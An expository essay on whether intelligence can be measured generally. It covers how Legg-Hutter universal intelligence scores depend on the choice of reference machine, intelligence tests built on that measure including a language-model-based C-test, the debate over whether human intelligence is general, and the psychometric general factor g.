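Suppose one environment, the orchard, rewards agents for trying new things, while another, the minefield, punishes them for it. One agent, the explorer, has an expected total reward of 0.9 in the orchard and 0.2 in the minefield. A more cautious agent, the settler, has an expected total reward of 0.5 in the orchard and 0.8 in the minefield. If the two agents do equally well everywhere else, only these two environments affect which ranks higher.

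| Reference machine | Orchard's program | Minefield's program | Explorer | Settler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 4 bits | 0.9/4 + 0.2/16 = 0.24 | 0.5/4 + 0.8/16 = 0.18 |
| Second | 4 bits | 2 bits | 0.9/16 + 0.2/4 = 0.11 | 0.5/16 + 0.8/4 = 0.23 |

The explorer is more intelligent on the first machine and the settler on the second. Neither agent has changed, and neither has either environment.

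The usual defence is the invariance theorem, by which the choice of universal machine matters only "up to a constant". *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the field's standard practice as treating the choice as largely insignificant and proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine. This works well for prediction, because changing the machine changes the limit on a predictor's mistakes by only a fixed amount, however long the sequence.

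It does not work for comparing agents' scores. The two machines in the table differ by just 2 bits on each environment, yet switching between them reverses the ranking. The constant is in the exponent, so a difference of c bits multiplies or divides a weight by 2ᶜ. If the machines never differ by more than 2 bits, the ranking is certain to stay the same only when one score is more than 16 times the other. If they can differ by 100 bits, one score would have to be about 10⁶⁰ times the other.

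Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a different reference machine could change the order of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Hibbard showed in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) that the effect can be large if the choice of machine is unrestricted. For any environment, there is a reference machine on which an agent's score is almost exactly half of its expected reward in that environment. His construction reserves the one-bit program "1" for the favoured environment and puts a long string of zeros before every other program. With eleven zeros, all the other environments together have less than a thousandth of the weight. If the favoured environment is chess, Deep Blue goes from scoring far below the table-keeper to scoring far above it.

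### AIXI on a bad machine

Leike and Hutter (2015) extended this to AIXI itself in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, and described their results as "entirely negative". AIXI uses a built-in reference machine to judge which environments are likely. It gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same machine, but its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible if the measure uses a different one.

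The proof starts from any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and constructs a machine that gives a very high weight to one particular environment. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment behaves like all the others combined. If the agent ever departs from the policy, it never receives any reward again. Following the policy produces no evidence against this environment, so AIXI never comes to consider it less likely. AIXI departs from the policy only if it expects the policy to earn almost no reward.

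Suppose the policy earns a reward by predicting every third digit of a sequence correctly and gets the rest wrong. An AIXI built on this machine can get only a third of the digits right forever, while an agent that tosses a coin gets half right. A bad enough policy can make AIXI arbitrarily bad on the ordinary measure.

Leike and Hutter also kept AIXI the same and changed the machine that the measure uses. They put 99.9 per cent of the weight on an environment that gives zero reward forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and the maximum reward if it is any other. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also proved that every computable policy, including "do nothing", gets nearly the top score on some machine. They concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, one that depends on the choice of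 machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a machine on which AIXI*tl*, a version of AIXI with limits on program length and computing time, never acts.

One proposal would exclude these contrived machines by accepting only those that can run an ordinary machine's programs after a short translation, and vice versa. But this depends on which machine counts as ordinary, and it might still allow bad machines. If AIXI obeys the threat until it expects a total reward below 0.001, its machine needs at most 10 extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary one. The reverse translation has to describe the policy, but a policy such as "do nothing" takes few bits to describe.

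Averaging over machines has not removed the dependence either. Markus Müller tried to weight each machine by how easily the others can simulate it, but Leike and Hutter report that no stable set of weights exists. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proved that a mixture over all universal machines is equivalent to some single universal machine, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine. Young proposes letting data adjust the weights, and the resulting predictor's average excess error shrinks to zero as its dataset grows. But this result concerns prediction, where an agent's mistakes do not cut it off from the evidence it needs.

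In a different defence, Legg and Veness (2011) argue in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that very powerful agents will score well on any machine if they can practise on sample environments before the test. This seems right for an agent that explores enough during practice. The obedient AIXI would not explore enough, because the threat would deter it just as much while practising. Leike and Hutter mention a modified agent that explores more and eventually does well on any machine, but to do this it must take actions that are, by its own estimate, probably very damaging or dangerous.

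### Equal weights again

Hibbard also considered the measure in a finite universe, where an environment is a *finite-state machine*, a table that lists the next state, the observation and the reward for each combination of state and action. Hibbard included only machines that never return to an earlier state and gave equal weight to all those with the same number of states. Every agent then has the same score, the average of the possible rewards, which is 0.5 if the rewards are 0 and 1.

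The reasoning is the same as for the No Free Lunch theorem for search. For every machine that gives a reward of 1 for some action in some state, an otherwise identical machine gives a reward of 0, and the agent cannot tell them apart before its only visit to that state. Hibbard argues that visiting each state at most once is a realistic condition, because irreversible processes prevent the universe as a whole from ever repeating a state.

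Legg and Hutter do not use equal weights, so the result does not refute their measure. It does show that restricting the measure to a finite set of environments would not be enough to make it useful. Hibbard wondered whether some reference machine would make all agents nearly tie on the original measure, and Leike and Hutter later constructed one for agents with a fixed lifetime. Their machine reads the start of each program as a list of which actions to reverse. All lists are equally likely, so a program that rewards pressing left has an equally likely counterpart that rewards pressing right.

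Hibbard's remedy is to write environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, and to set a minimum and maximum program length. Short programs of this kind mostly respond smoothly to an agent's actions, so similar situations tend to have similar outcomes. Hibbard acknowledges that this skews the environments towards the physical world.

### Whether simple environments matter most

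Even on a reasonable machine, the weights fall so quickly that complex environments hardly affect an agent's score. If the shortest program for chess takes 1,000 bits, perfect play adds at most about 10⁻³⁰¹, while an improvement of 0.001 in a single 20-bit environment adds about 10⁻⁹. Most of the work people want an AGI to do, such as running a company or treating patients, would presumably need much longer programs than chess.

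Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, since an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations and the measure should reward it for doing so. Hibbard objects that this confuses questions with answers. Short programs make good answers when an agent is trying to explain what it sees, but in this measure the programs are the questions, and longer programs pose harder ones, which arguably deserve more weight. Hibbard concedes that the weights must eventually approach zero because there are infinitely many environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

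A complex environment need not be difficult, though. Legg and Hutter describe one that has a rich structure but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They weight environments by complexity, not difficulty, because they want to reward agents for modelling their surroundings in the simplest way. Their best argument is that the same learning ability is useful in simple and complex environments. An agent that can find any simple pattern also has an advantage in business and medicine, even if those fields contribute almost nothing to its score directly.

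It is unclear how well this holds for people. Legg and Hutter suggest that humans might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. In that case the measure would be free of human bias but might rank a simple program close to a human. Some people would take this as a discovery about humans, and others as evidence that the measure leaves out much of what they mean by intelligence.

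### Tests based on the measure

Legg and Veness turned the formula into a working test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. They generate programs by choosing random bits, run each program as an environment, and average the agent's rewards. A particular program of n bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs appear more often and no one needs to calculate any environment's complexity. The reference machine is BF, a language with only eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for random numbers. They discard programs that take more than 1,000 steps to respond. One bit of each program determines whether its rewards are reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero.

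Most agents were tested on 10,000 sampled programs. In runs of 100,000 turns, the scores had the expected order. The random agent scored lowest, followed by an agent that only tracked the average reward of each action, then several versions of a standard learning method called Q-learning, and finally an approximation of AIXI. The AIXI approximation did relatively worse in shorter runs because it learned slowly, so the ranking depended on how long the agents had to learn. Changing the number of symbols, or the order of observations and rewards, did not change the results qualitatively.

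Legg and Veness find it encouraging that the first machine they tried gave sensible results. This is some evidence that natural machines give similar results, but they tested only versions of BF, and they say other machines need testing. For example, they expect a machine resembling the language Lisp to give more weight to environments that can be described compactly using lists.

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a "universal intelligence test" in 2010, meant to work for animals, machines and even extraterrestrials. A later version by Hernández-Orallo's group used tiny environments with three, six or nine states, and estimated their complexity with an ordinary file-compression program. According to Legg and Veness, humans did no better on this version than simple Q-learning. They suspect that the random patterns in these environments suited algorithms.

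In an older approach, Hernández-Orallo's C-test of 1998, the test-taker predicts the next item in a series of letters. After a, d, g, j, the answer is m. The test measures complexity by adding the length of a program to the logarithm of its running time, which makes complexity computable. It also accepts a series only if all the programs of nearly minimal length agree on how it continues. The series a, b, b, c, c fails because "the nth letter n times" continues with c and "one a, then each letter twice" continues with d. Legg and Hutter note that this rule makes the test less sensitive to the reference machine. Their main objection is that predicting a series does not require an agent to explore or act.

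### Language models as reference machines

Legg and Veness observed that the reference machine could also resemble the real world, so that the weight of each challenge reflected how likely an agent was to meet it. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, takes a step in this direction with a new C-test whose reference machine is a language model. A program is an instruction in English, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". Its length in bits depends on the probability the model assigns to those words, given the start of the series. An item's difficulty is the length of the instruction plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model processes in following it, minimized over all instructions that make the model continue the series correctly. Instructions that use familiar facts can therefore be short, whereas a program on a minimal machine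 would have to spell out the list of countries.

The first version of the test began with 151 items. Qwen3-14B, a reference model with 14 billion parameters, certified 51 of them as having one defensible answer and an instruction that produces it. Twelve language models then took the test. They succeeded less often on harder items, with a correlation of −0.79 between difficulty and success. For the ten models that also appear in a widely used index of AI capabilities, ability on the test and position in the index had a correlation of 0.76. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a fitted success rate below one in three on items above about 190 bits, and the hardest certified item was at 380 bits. A small model can therefore certify questions that much stronger models fail, which is useful when human examiners can no longer write hard enough ones.

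The new test fixes the measure by deliberately choosing a reference machine, but its results still depend on that choice. When a smaller model from the same family was the reference machine, only 32 items were certified, and their difficulty ratings were generally higher. The items are in English and draw mainly on Western culture, which Hernández-Orallo acknowledges as a bias. Other languages and cultures could have their own versions with a different model as the reference machine, but a bit in one version would not be the same unit as a bit in another.

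## Whether human intelligence is general

Most definitions of AGI use people as the example of general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks people are a bad example. According to *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* in the Hindustan Times, he told a summit in India in February 2026 that humans are "extremely specialised" and think they are general only because they cannot imagine problems they would not understand. If he is right, a machine that matched people at everything would still not be general.

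### The case that people are specialised

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, LeCun and his co-authors make the full case against calling human intelligence general. They consider two arguments for calling it general. The first is that an average educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning, walking, recognising objects and thinking abstractly. The second is that people can learn to specialise in anything, from medicine to plumbing. The paper calls both arguments circular because each defines generality by what people can do and then uses people as the model of it.

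Some researchers argue that evolution fitted people to the tasks that mattered for survival. Walking across a cluttered room feels easier than playing chess, but engineers found chess much easier to automate. This contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, suggests that how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it needs.

Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. Programs that play far better than Carlsen are not particularly hard to write, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. But losing to computers shows that people play chess at a low level, not that their abilities are narrow. An athlete who comes tenth in every event of a decathlon is still an all-rounder. LeCun attributes human weakness at chess to a lack of speed and memory for exploring possible moves, and those limits affect many tasks, whether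 or not evolution prepared people for them.

*Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes a more direct example from LeCun. About a million nerve fibres carry signals from each eye to the brain. If a device implanted in infancy reconnected these fibres in a fixed random order, all the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun thinks the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Connections in the visual cortex are mostly local, which gives it an inductive bias towards images in which neighbouring points are related. A learner without this bias would do equally well with either arrangement, though it would probably need far more examples.

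The thought experiment of shuffling the optic nerve's fibres is plausible, but it concerns only one part of the brain. A scientist with a computer and recordings from the shuffled nerve could probably work out the original arrangement, because neighbouring fibres would tend to be active together. Human vision might fail to adapt to the shuffling even though human reasoning could deal with it.

Yampolskiy takes further examples from François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads and cannot handle four-dimensional shapes. When they have to find the longest route through a set of cities instead of the shortest, they do worse than they would by always going next to the farthest remaining city.

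LeCun and his co-authors add that some animals can echolocate, which people cannot do well, and that people do not notice their own blind spots. This is a fair warning about any list of tasks that people compile, since it will probably favour what people can do. But people can see some of the gaps. Yampolskiy mentions programs that predict from a picture of the retina whether someone smokes, and others that extract passwords from the sound of typing. People cannot do these things unaided, yet they thought of the tasks and built the programs. There may be many more tasks that nobody can conceive of, but nobody can estimate from this argument how many there are or how much they matter.

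### The exchange of December 2025

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun used that phrase on a podcast, where he also called human generality an illusion. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

Hassabis agreed that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines. He found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, as well as science and the Boeing 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

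Goldfeder and colleagues answer that they do distinguish between acting intelligently in all computable environments and being able to adapt to any computable task, and that people can do neither. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine. Even if it is, they argue, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

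### Running any program and learning any task

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a *universal* Turing machine can run any program. Alan Turing based the idea on a person calculating with pencil and paper, so a person with enough paper and patience can also run any program. Most people cannot multiply 317 by 913 in their heads (Yampolskiy's example), but anyone who knows long multiplication can work out the answer, 289,421, on paper. Someone who is bad at finding long routes can follow the farthest-city rule with a map and a ruler.

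A beginner could beat Magnus Carlsen at chess by working through a chess program by hand. If the program takes a trillion steps to choose a move and the beginner completes one step per second, each move would take about 32,000 years. The beginner would eventually win without learning to play chess well, because all the skill came from whoever wrote the program.

So for every computable task, there is a program that a person could follow. Learning every task is much harder, because a single learner would have to find the right program for each one from experience. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, published by Walker, the physicist David Deutsch says that a universal machine can be programmed to do whatever any other computer does, but comes with almost none of the necessary knowledge. He also points out that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer.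 The washing machine isn't generally intelligent, so being an approximate Turing machine isn't enough for general intelligence.

Taken literally, Hassabis's claim about learning anything computable is false. Putnam showed that every machine predictor gets some computable sequence wrong at every step, and Legg shows in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that this holds even with unlimited time, storage and data. Predicting with probabilities doesn't help because, as Sterkenburg explains, one can always choose a next digit that the predictor gives a probability of at most 50 per cent. If the brain is a computer, as Hassabis assumes, it can never learn some computable sequences.

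Hassabis may have meant only that some version of the brain's architecture could learn each task. That condition is much easier to meet, because a version that already contained the right program for a task would count as able to learn it.

Legg also shows that, for any number n, some predictor can eventually learn every sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate. It runs those programs side by side and follows one that agrees with the data so far. Any such predictor must be at least roughly n bits long, so greater breadth requires a more complex learner. But no fixed limit applies to all learners, and the sequences that a particular learner cannot learn may be of little practical interest. Constructing a sequence that a particular person could not learn would require simulating that person's guess at every step.

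### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that people are universal, in the sense that human brains can think anything an AGI can. He holds that the only limits are speed and memory, which technology can remove. He reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanations. People do this by guessing at explanations and criticising their guesses, and he argues that any other thinking being would have to work in fundamentally the same way.

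Human intelligence may not be general, because some ideas might be beyond any human brain, just as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch addresses this possibility in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. If understanding an idea required a special piece of brain, he says, that piece could only be another computer, so engineers could build a device that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain. Such a device may be possible, but the person using it might still not understand the idea, because the device might do the understanding for them, as a calculator finds square roots for people who do not know how.

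Patel raised a different problem, citing a survey in which between 21 and 24 per cent of American adults could not do basic tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. If these people could never understand quantum computing, people in general are not universal explainers. Deutsch replied that they lack the relevant knowledge and culture rather than the capacity, except in cases such as brain damage. He compared them to a man who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Patel answered that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of 0.8, which suggests that biology matters. Deutsch said that some unknown feature of how adults treat the children might explain the similarity.

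Deutsch could be right about many individuals, but his reply makes the theory very hard to test. Whenever someone fails to learn something, he can say that they would have succeeded with different knowledge or motives.

Deutsch's historical evidence is better. He says nobody in 1900 would have guessed that the properties of the uranium atom would provide a way to generate more electricity by 2000. Human brains evolved without any need to think about uranium, yet people worked out how to use it. This is good evidence that human abilities extend far beyond the problems of survival, but it does not show that they extend to everything.

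### What people can do with tools

Deutsch notes that people have used technology to help them think since they invented writing and tallying. He also claims that early humans could think creatively for hundreds of thousands of years, during which almost nothing changed. His explanation, that their cultures suppressed new ideas, is speculative. Whatever the cause, the long standstill suggests that a human brain alone could not produce the achievements that impress Hassabis, which also required knowledge built up over many generations.

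Whether a person can do a task therefore depends heavily on what help they are allowed. These are rough judgments on some of the tasks above.

| Task | Unaided | With pencil and paper | With computers and instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two ten-digit numbers | Very few people | Yes | Yes |
| Beat Carlsen at chess | Very few people | Yes, given many thousands of years | Yes |
| Locate objects by their echoes | Poorly | Poorly | Yes, with sonar |
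| Recover the arrangement of a shuffled optic nerve | No | Far too slow | Probably |

The last column counts the chess program's skill as the person's. It is reasonable to object to this if the question is about brains, but anyone who compares people with AI systems should apply the same rule to both, and AI systems often run programs and search the web.

### Why counting functions does not help

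Goldfeder and colleagues' answer to Hassabis depends on there being so many possible functions that nobody could represent more than a negligible share of them. But this is true of every possible mind, and of things that are not minds.

A person can represent vastly more functions than a thermostat can, but still almost none of all possible functions. If that makes people narrow, then everything is narrow, including any AI that Goldfeder and colleagues want built.

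People can do more *worthwhile* tasks than thermostats can, but measuring the difference requires weighting tasks by their worth. The co-authors accept that some tasks matter more than others, since they want AI to concentrate on useful ones. So the functions that people cannot represent should count against the generality of human intelligence only if those functions are useful.

### Three senses of "general"

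Much of the disagreement comes from using "general" for three different properties. A *universal* system can learn every task in some unrestricted class. A *broad* system can already do many different kinds of task. An *adaptable* system can learn unfamiliar tasks from limited experience.

LeCun is right that people are not universal. Legg proved that no computer program is either, at least if being universal includes being able to learn to predict every computable sequence. For any program that makes predictions, there is a sequence that it cannot learn to predict but another program can. Yampolskiy calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, and argues that an AGI would meet this standard although people do not. Legg's proof implies that no AGI that runs on a computer could meet it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* uses "universality" more modestly, to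 mean competence at any task that could be practically tackled in our universe, which Legg's proof does not rule out. Deutsch in effect claims that people with the right technology have something like this, but he has not proved it.

People can do a wider range of tasks than a chess program or a thermostat. This would still be true if the list of tasks included many that people do badly, so the comparison is not circular. But an individual can do far fewer tasks than humanity as a whole. Hardly anyone is a surgeon, a plumber and a chess grandmaster, and Yampolskiy observes that people cannot simply copy skills from one another as machines might.

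The best case for calling human intelligence general is that people are adaptable. Chollet notes that people today handle situations that no human faced during our evolutionary history, and can adjust to very new ones after little experience. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people adapt well only "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". But people have learned chess, surgery and nuclear physics, so either that range includes these tasks and is hardly narrow, or people have adapted to tasks outside it. Hassabis's remark about the invention of chess is a good argument for human generality in this sense, whether or not the brain is a Turing machine.

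The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people can quickly learn a wide range of things, and they make adaptability the core of the goal they propose in place of AGI. They object mostly to calling this ability "general". Chollet does use the word, but he concedes that human abilities are general only in a limited sense.

A system can also be broad without being very adaptable. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in May 2026 that he would probably have called current models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. But according to The Decoder, he thought they still could not learn from experience.

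## What the general factor in human intelligence tests shows

Psychologists were measuring what they called general intelligence long before anyone tried to build it. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single variable, the *general factor* or *g*. If g is an ability that underlies all mental work, then general intelligence exists and a machine might have it too. But g is much less help in defining AGI if it only summarises how people's scores correlate.

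### Spearman's school marks

Charles Spearman started this research in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). He noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects seemed to have little in common. A correlation expresses such a tendency as a number. It is 1 if two sets of marks rise and fall exactly together, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.

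doc.surf's *g factor (psychometrics)* gives the correlations between six subjects: classics, French, English, mathematics, music and pitch (telling musical notes apart). All fifteen are positive. Psychologists call this pattern the *positive manifold*, meaning that scores on different mental tests are all positively correlated across the people who take them.

Spearman's explanation was that each mark has three parts:

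mark = loading × g + a part specific to the subject + chance.

A subject's *loading* is its correlation with g. If the specific parts are uncorrelated with one another, two subjects correlate only because both depend on g, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings. The loadings here range from 0.96 for classics to 0.65 for music.

| Pair of subjects | Actual correlation | Product of the loadings |
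|---|---|---|
| Classics and French | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| French and mathematics | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| English and pitch | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Mathematics and pitch | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Pitch and music | 0.40 | 0.43 |

Each of the fifteen correlations is within 0.06 of the product. Squaring a subject's loading gives the share of the differences in that subject that g accounts for, which averages 63 per cent across these six subjects. Methods like this, which summarise many correlated scores with a few underlying variables, are called *factor analysis*.

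### From one factor to a hierarchy

*g, a Statistical Myth*, by the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007), describes how Spearman's model failed once psychologists applied it to larger and more varied sets of tests. Some tests correlated more closely than g could explain. For example, the correlation between two vocabulary tests is usually higher than the product of their loadings on g, because both depend on knowing words. Louis Thurstone developed models with several factors and thought people had several separate intelligences.

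But people's scores on these separate factors also correlate. Researchers can therefore run a second factor analysis on the factors themselves, which puts g at the top of a hierarchy. John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 sets of test scores from the twentieth century. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that the tests correlated positively in every set, including those from researchers who had reported no general factor. The general factor accounted for about 40 per cent of the differences in people's performance, and sometimes more.

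The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model combines Carroll's results with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn. It has individual tests at the bottom, about ten broad abilities in the middle and g at the top. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallised ability (using what one has learned), short-term memory and processing speed. In this model, a score on a vocabulary test depends on g, crystallised ability, skills particular to that test, and luck.

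Some broad abilities correlate much more strongly with g than others. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues analysed a battery (a set of tests that the same people take) in *Just one g* (2004), and found that numerical reasoning had a loading of 0.98 on g and memory only 0.50. g therefore accounted for 96 per cent of the differences between people in numerical reasoning, but 25 per cent of the differences in memory.

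Researchers still disagree about how to divide up the abilities in the middle of the hierarchy, below g. Johnson and Bouchard (2005) found that a model with verbal and perceptual abilities fitted scores from 42 tests substantially better than one with fluid and crystallised abilities. Both models have g at the top.

### Differences between people

All of these figures describe how people differ from one another, not how many things anyone can do. Suppose three people score 10, 20 and 30 on an arithmetic test and 12, 22 and 32 on a vocabulary test. The correlation between the tests is 1, and it would still be 1 if all three people improved by 50 points on both. A group of people who could do nothing except add and spell might have a very strong g. If everyone had exactly the same abilities, there would be no g, however much they could do, because there would be no differences to summarise.

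James Flynn found that average intelligence test scores rose from one generation to the next in the mid-twentieth century, for reasons that remain unclear. Deary and colleagues point out that this rise does not make the tests any worse at ranking people of the same generation.

van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, warn against inferring from the general factor that the brain contains a general intelligence module. They compare it to chess, where the amount of practice may explain why some people play better than others but says almost nothing about how anyone plays.

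Shalizi ran a similar analysis on ten measurements of different car models, including price, weight, engine size and fuel economy. The leading factor correlated positively with everything except fuel economy, and was essentially the car's size. It is a good summary of how cars differ, but it is not a part of the car.

The general factor, g, is not the same as breadth or adaptability. Someone with an average g can hold a conversation, cook a meal and learn to drive, which is a very wide range of abilities. Someone with a high g scores higher than most people on the tests. Neither fact shows how people as a group compare with a machine.

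### Three tests with no ability in common

A single ability behind all the tests is a natural explanation for the positive manifold. In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) argued that Spearman's evidence was equally consistent with a general ability and with none. He supported this with experiments in which he used dice to simulate test scores.

A small version needs only three abilities, a, b and c. They are independent, so knowing how good someone is at one tells you nothing about the other two, and each has a variance of 1 (variance is a measure of how much people differ). There are three tests:

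- Test 1 measures a + b.
- Test 2 measures b + c.
- Test 3 measures a + c.

Each test has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. Any two tests share exactly one ability, so their covariance, the variation they have in common, is 1, and their correlation is 1/2.

The *first principal component* is the weighted sum of the tests that captures the most variance. Here it weights all three tests equally. If we rescale each test to a variance of 1, the total variance is 3, and the component captures 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 of it, or two-thirds. Spearman's model also fits perfectly, with a loading of 0.71 on every test, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. Both results occur even though no ability is common to all three tests.

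The component measures the total of the three abilities, because adding up the three tests gives 2a + 2b + 2c. It would probably be useful for predicting success at work that needed all three, but it is not a fourth ability that causes the others.

In Cato Unbound's *The Fundamental Intuition*, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer makes a similar argument with two unrelated abilities, h and i. If every test needs some mixture of the two, and being good at either never lowers a score, then no two tests can correlate negatively. A test that measures 3h + i and one that measures h + 3i have a correlation of 0.6. Tests can therefore all correlate positively, however many abilities they measure. If there is more than one, Turkheimer compares g to a line of longitude, which helps locate places on a map but isn't something geologists could find on the ground.

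### Shalizi's simulations

Fitting a single factor to only three tests is not very impressive. Shalizi tried a larger version with eleven tests, the number in a widely used intelligence scale. Each test drew on a random selection from a pool of 500 shared abilities and on some abilities of its own. All 2,766 abilities were independent and equally variable. He generated scores for 1,000 imaginary people and ran a factor analysis.

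One factor described 48 per cent of the variance, and a standard statistical check did not indicate that a second was needed. Only three of the 500 shared abilities contributed to all eleven tests. When Shalizi repeated the simulation a thousand times with new selections, one factor described an average of 29 per cent of the variance.

He also left out abilities altogether and filled tables of correlations with random numbers between 0 and 1, keeping only tables that real scores could produce. Across a thousand such tables for five tests, a single factor accounted for 47 per cent of the variance on average.

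| Imaginary tests | Range of the random correlations | Average share for one factor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 to 1 | 47% |
| 6 | 0 to 1 | 43% |
| 5 | 0 to 0.5 | 29% |

Shalizi estimates that g describes between a quarter and two-thirds of the variance on real intelligence tests, most often about a third. Random positive correlations can produce a share this large, so it is not evidence of a single cause.

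If every correlation in a table is positive, a theorem guarantees that one factor describes more of the variance than any other and that every test has a positive loading on it. Deary and colleagues reject the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's claim that g is a necessary product of the statistical methods. Their view is compatible with the theorem, because nothing in factor analysis makes the correlations positive. The positive correlations are a fact about people, since those who are good with words could have been bad with numbers but usually are not.

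Shalizi argues that intelligence tests correlate because psychologists choose tests that do. They accept a new test partly because its scores correlate with those of existing tests, then cite the correlations as evidence for g. In one of his random tables, the second of five tests had a loading of only 0.28. Dropping it, as a test designer might, raised the factor's share of the variance from 56 to 68 per cent. If designers have been doing this for a century, the positive manifold might result from their choice of tests.

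### Whether different batteries find the same g

Carroll's survey is one reply to the objection that the correlations come from how the tests were selected. Thurstone and others who believed in separate intelligences had no reason to choose tests that would produce a general factor, but their tests still correlated positively. Selection could have strengthened the correlations, but it is hard to see how it could have created all of them.

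A more demanding check is whether test batteries designed by different people give the same g. Johnson and Bouchard recount that supporters of the theory of fluid and crystallised ability had argued against general intelligence mainly because they expected g to change with the tests. Shalizi likewise predicted that general factors from different batteries would agree only by luck.

Johnson and colleagues tested it on 436 adults, most of them twins who had grown up apart or members of the twins' families. They took 42 tests from three batteries based on different ideas of what mental ability consists of. One emphasised inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, another emphasised visual patterns, and the third was more balanced and mostly asked for open answers instead of multiple choice. The researchers worked out a separate hierarchy for each battery, then estimated the correlations between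 the three general factors as 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard (2008), in *Still just 1 g*, repeated the study with 500 Dutch seamen and five test batteries, which included many tests of perception and dexterity but few that used words. Almost all the correlations between the batteries' general factors were at least 0.95. The exceptions involved a battery of only four very similar pattern-completion puzzles, and the lowest was 0.77.

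Shalizi's prediction was therefore wrong for broad batteries. But the results do not refute Thomson. Suppose there is a large pool of independent abilities, and each test draws equally on a random half of them. Any two tests then have a correlation of about 0.5, and the total scores on two separate batteries of k tests have a correlation of about

k / (k + 1),

which is 0.80 for four tests and 0.92 for eleven. If a single cause lies behind every test, with a loading of 0.71, the formula is exactly the same. Studies like Johnson's estimate the correlation after removing whatever is peculiar to individual tests, and this brings it up to about 1 in either case. Two large batteries agree because both sample the pool thoroughly, much as two large opinion polls agree without there being a single typical voter.

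The same formula explains why small batteries are less reliable. Major (2010), in *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence*, drew random sets of eight, four and two tests from the 42 that the twins and their families took, then added one further test at a time. The resulting estimates of g had average correlations of 0.93, 0.89 and 0.81, respectively, with the estimate from all 42 tests. A single test's loading could vary greatly depending on which tests accompanied it. In the two-test sets, the loadings of a puzzle about copying patterns with coloured blocks ranged from 0.47 to 0.93.

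Narrow batteries have a similar problem. Beier, Kell and Lang (2019), in *Commenting on the "Great Debate"*, argue that the content of the tests largely determines the content of the general factor. They dispute Spearman's view that any test would do for measuring g if it correlated highly enough with g. They suggest that a general factor from an American military test that relies heavily on knowledge might look very different from one based on reasoning puzzles.

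Even the broadest test batteries are not a random sample of mental tasks. Johnson and colleagues left out a test of aesthetic judgement because they judged it not directly relevant to cognitive ability. Their participants also skipped tests of drawing, originality and hearing to save time. No battery tests how well people comfort a friend or run a shop. So g depends on the choice of tasks, as every overall score does, but as long as the tasks are of the kind psychologists usually choose, the exact selection matters surprisingly little.

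### Prediction without a known cause

These studies are good evidence that g is a real regularity in test scores. This is different from claiming that g predicts what happens to people outside the test room, or that g is a single thing in the head. People arguing about intelligence often treat evidence for one of these three separate claims as evidence for all of them.

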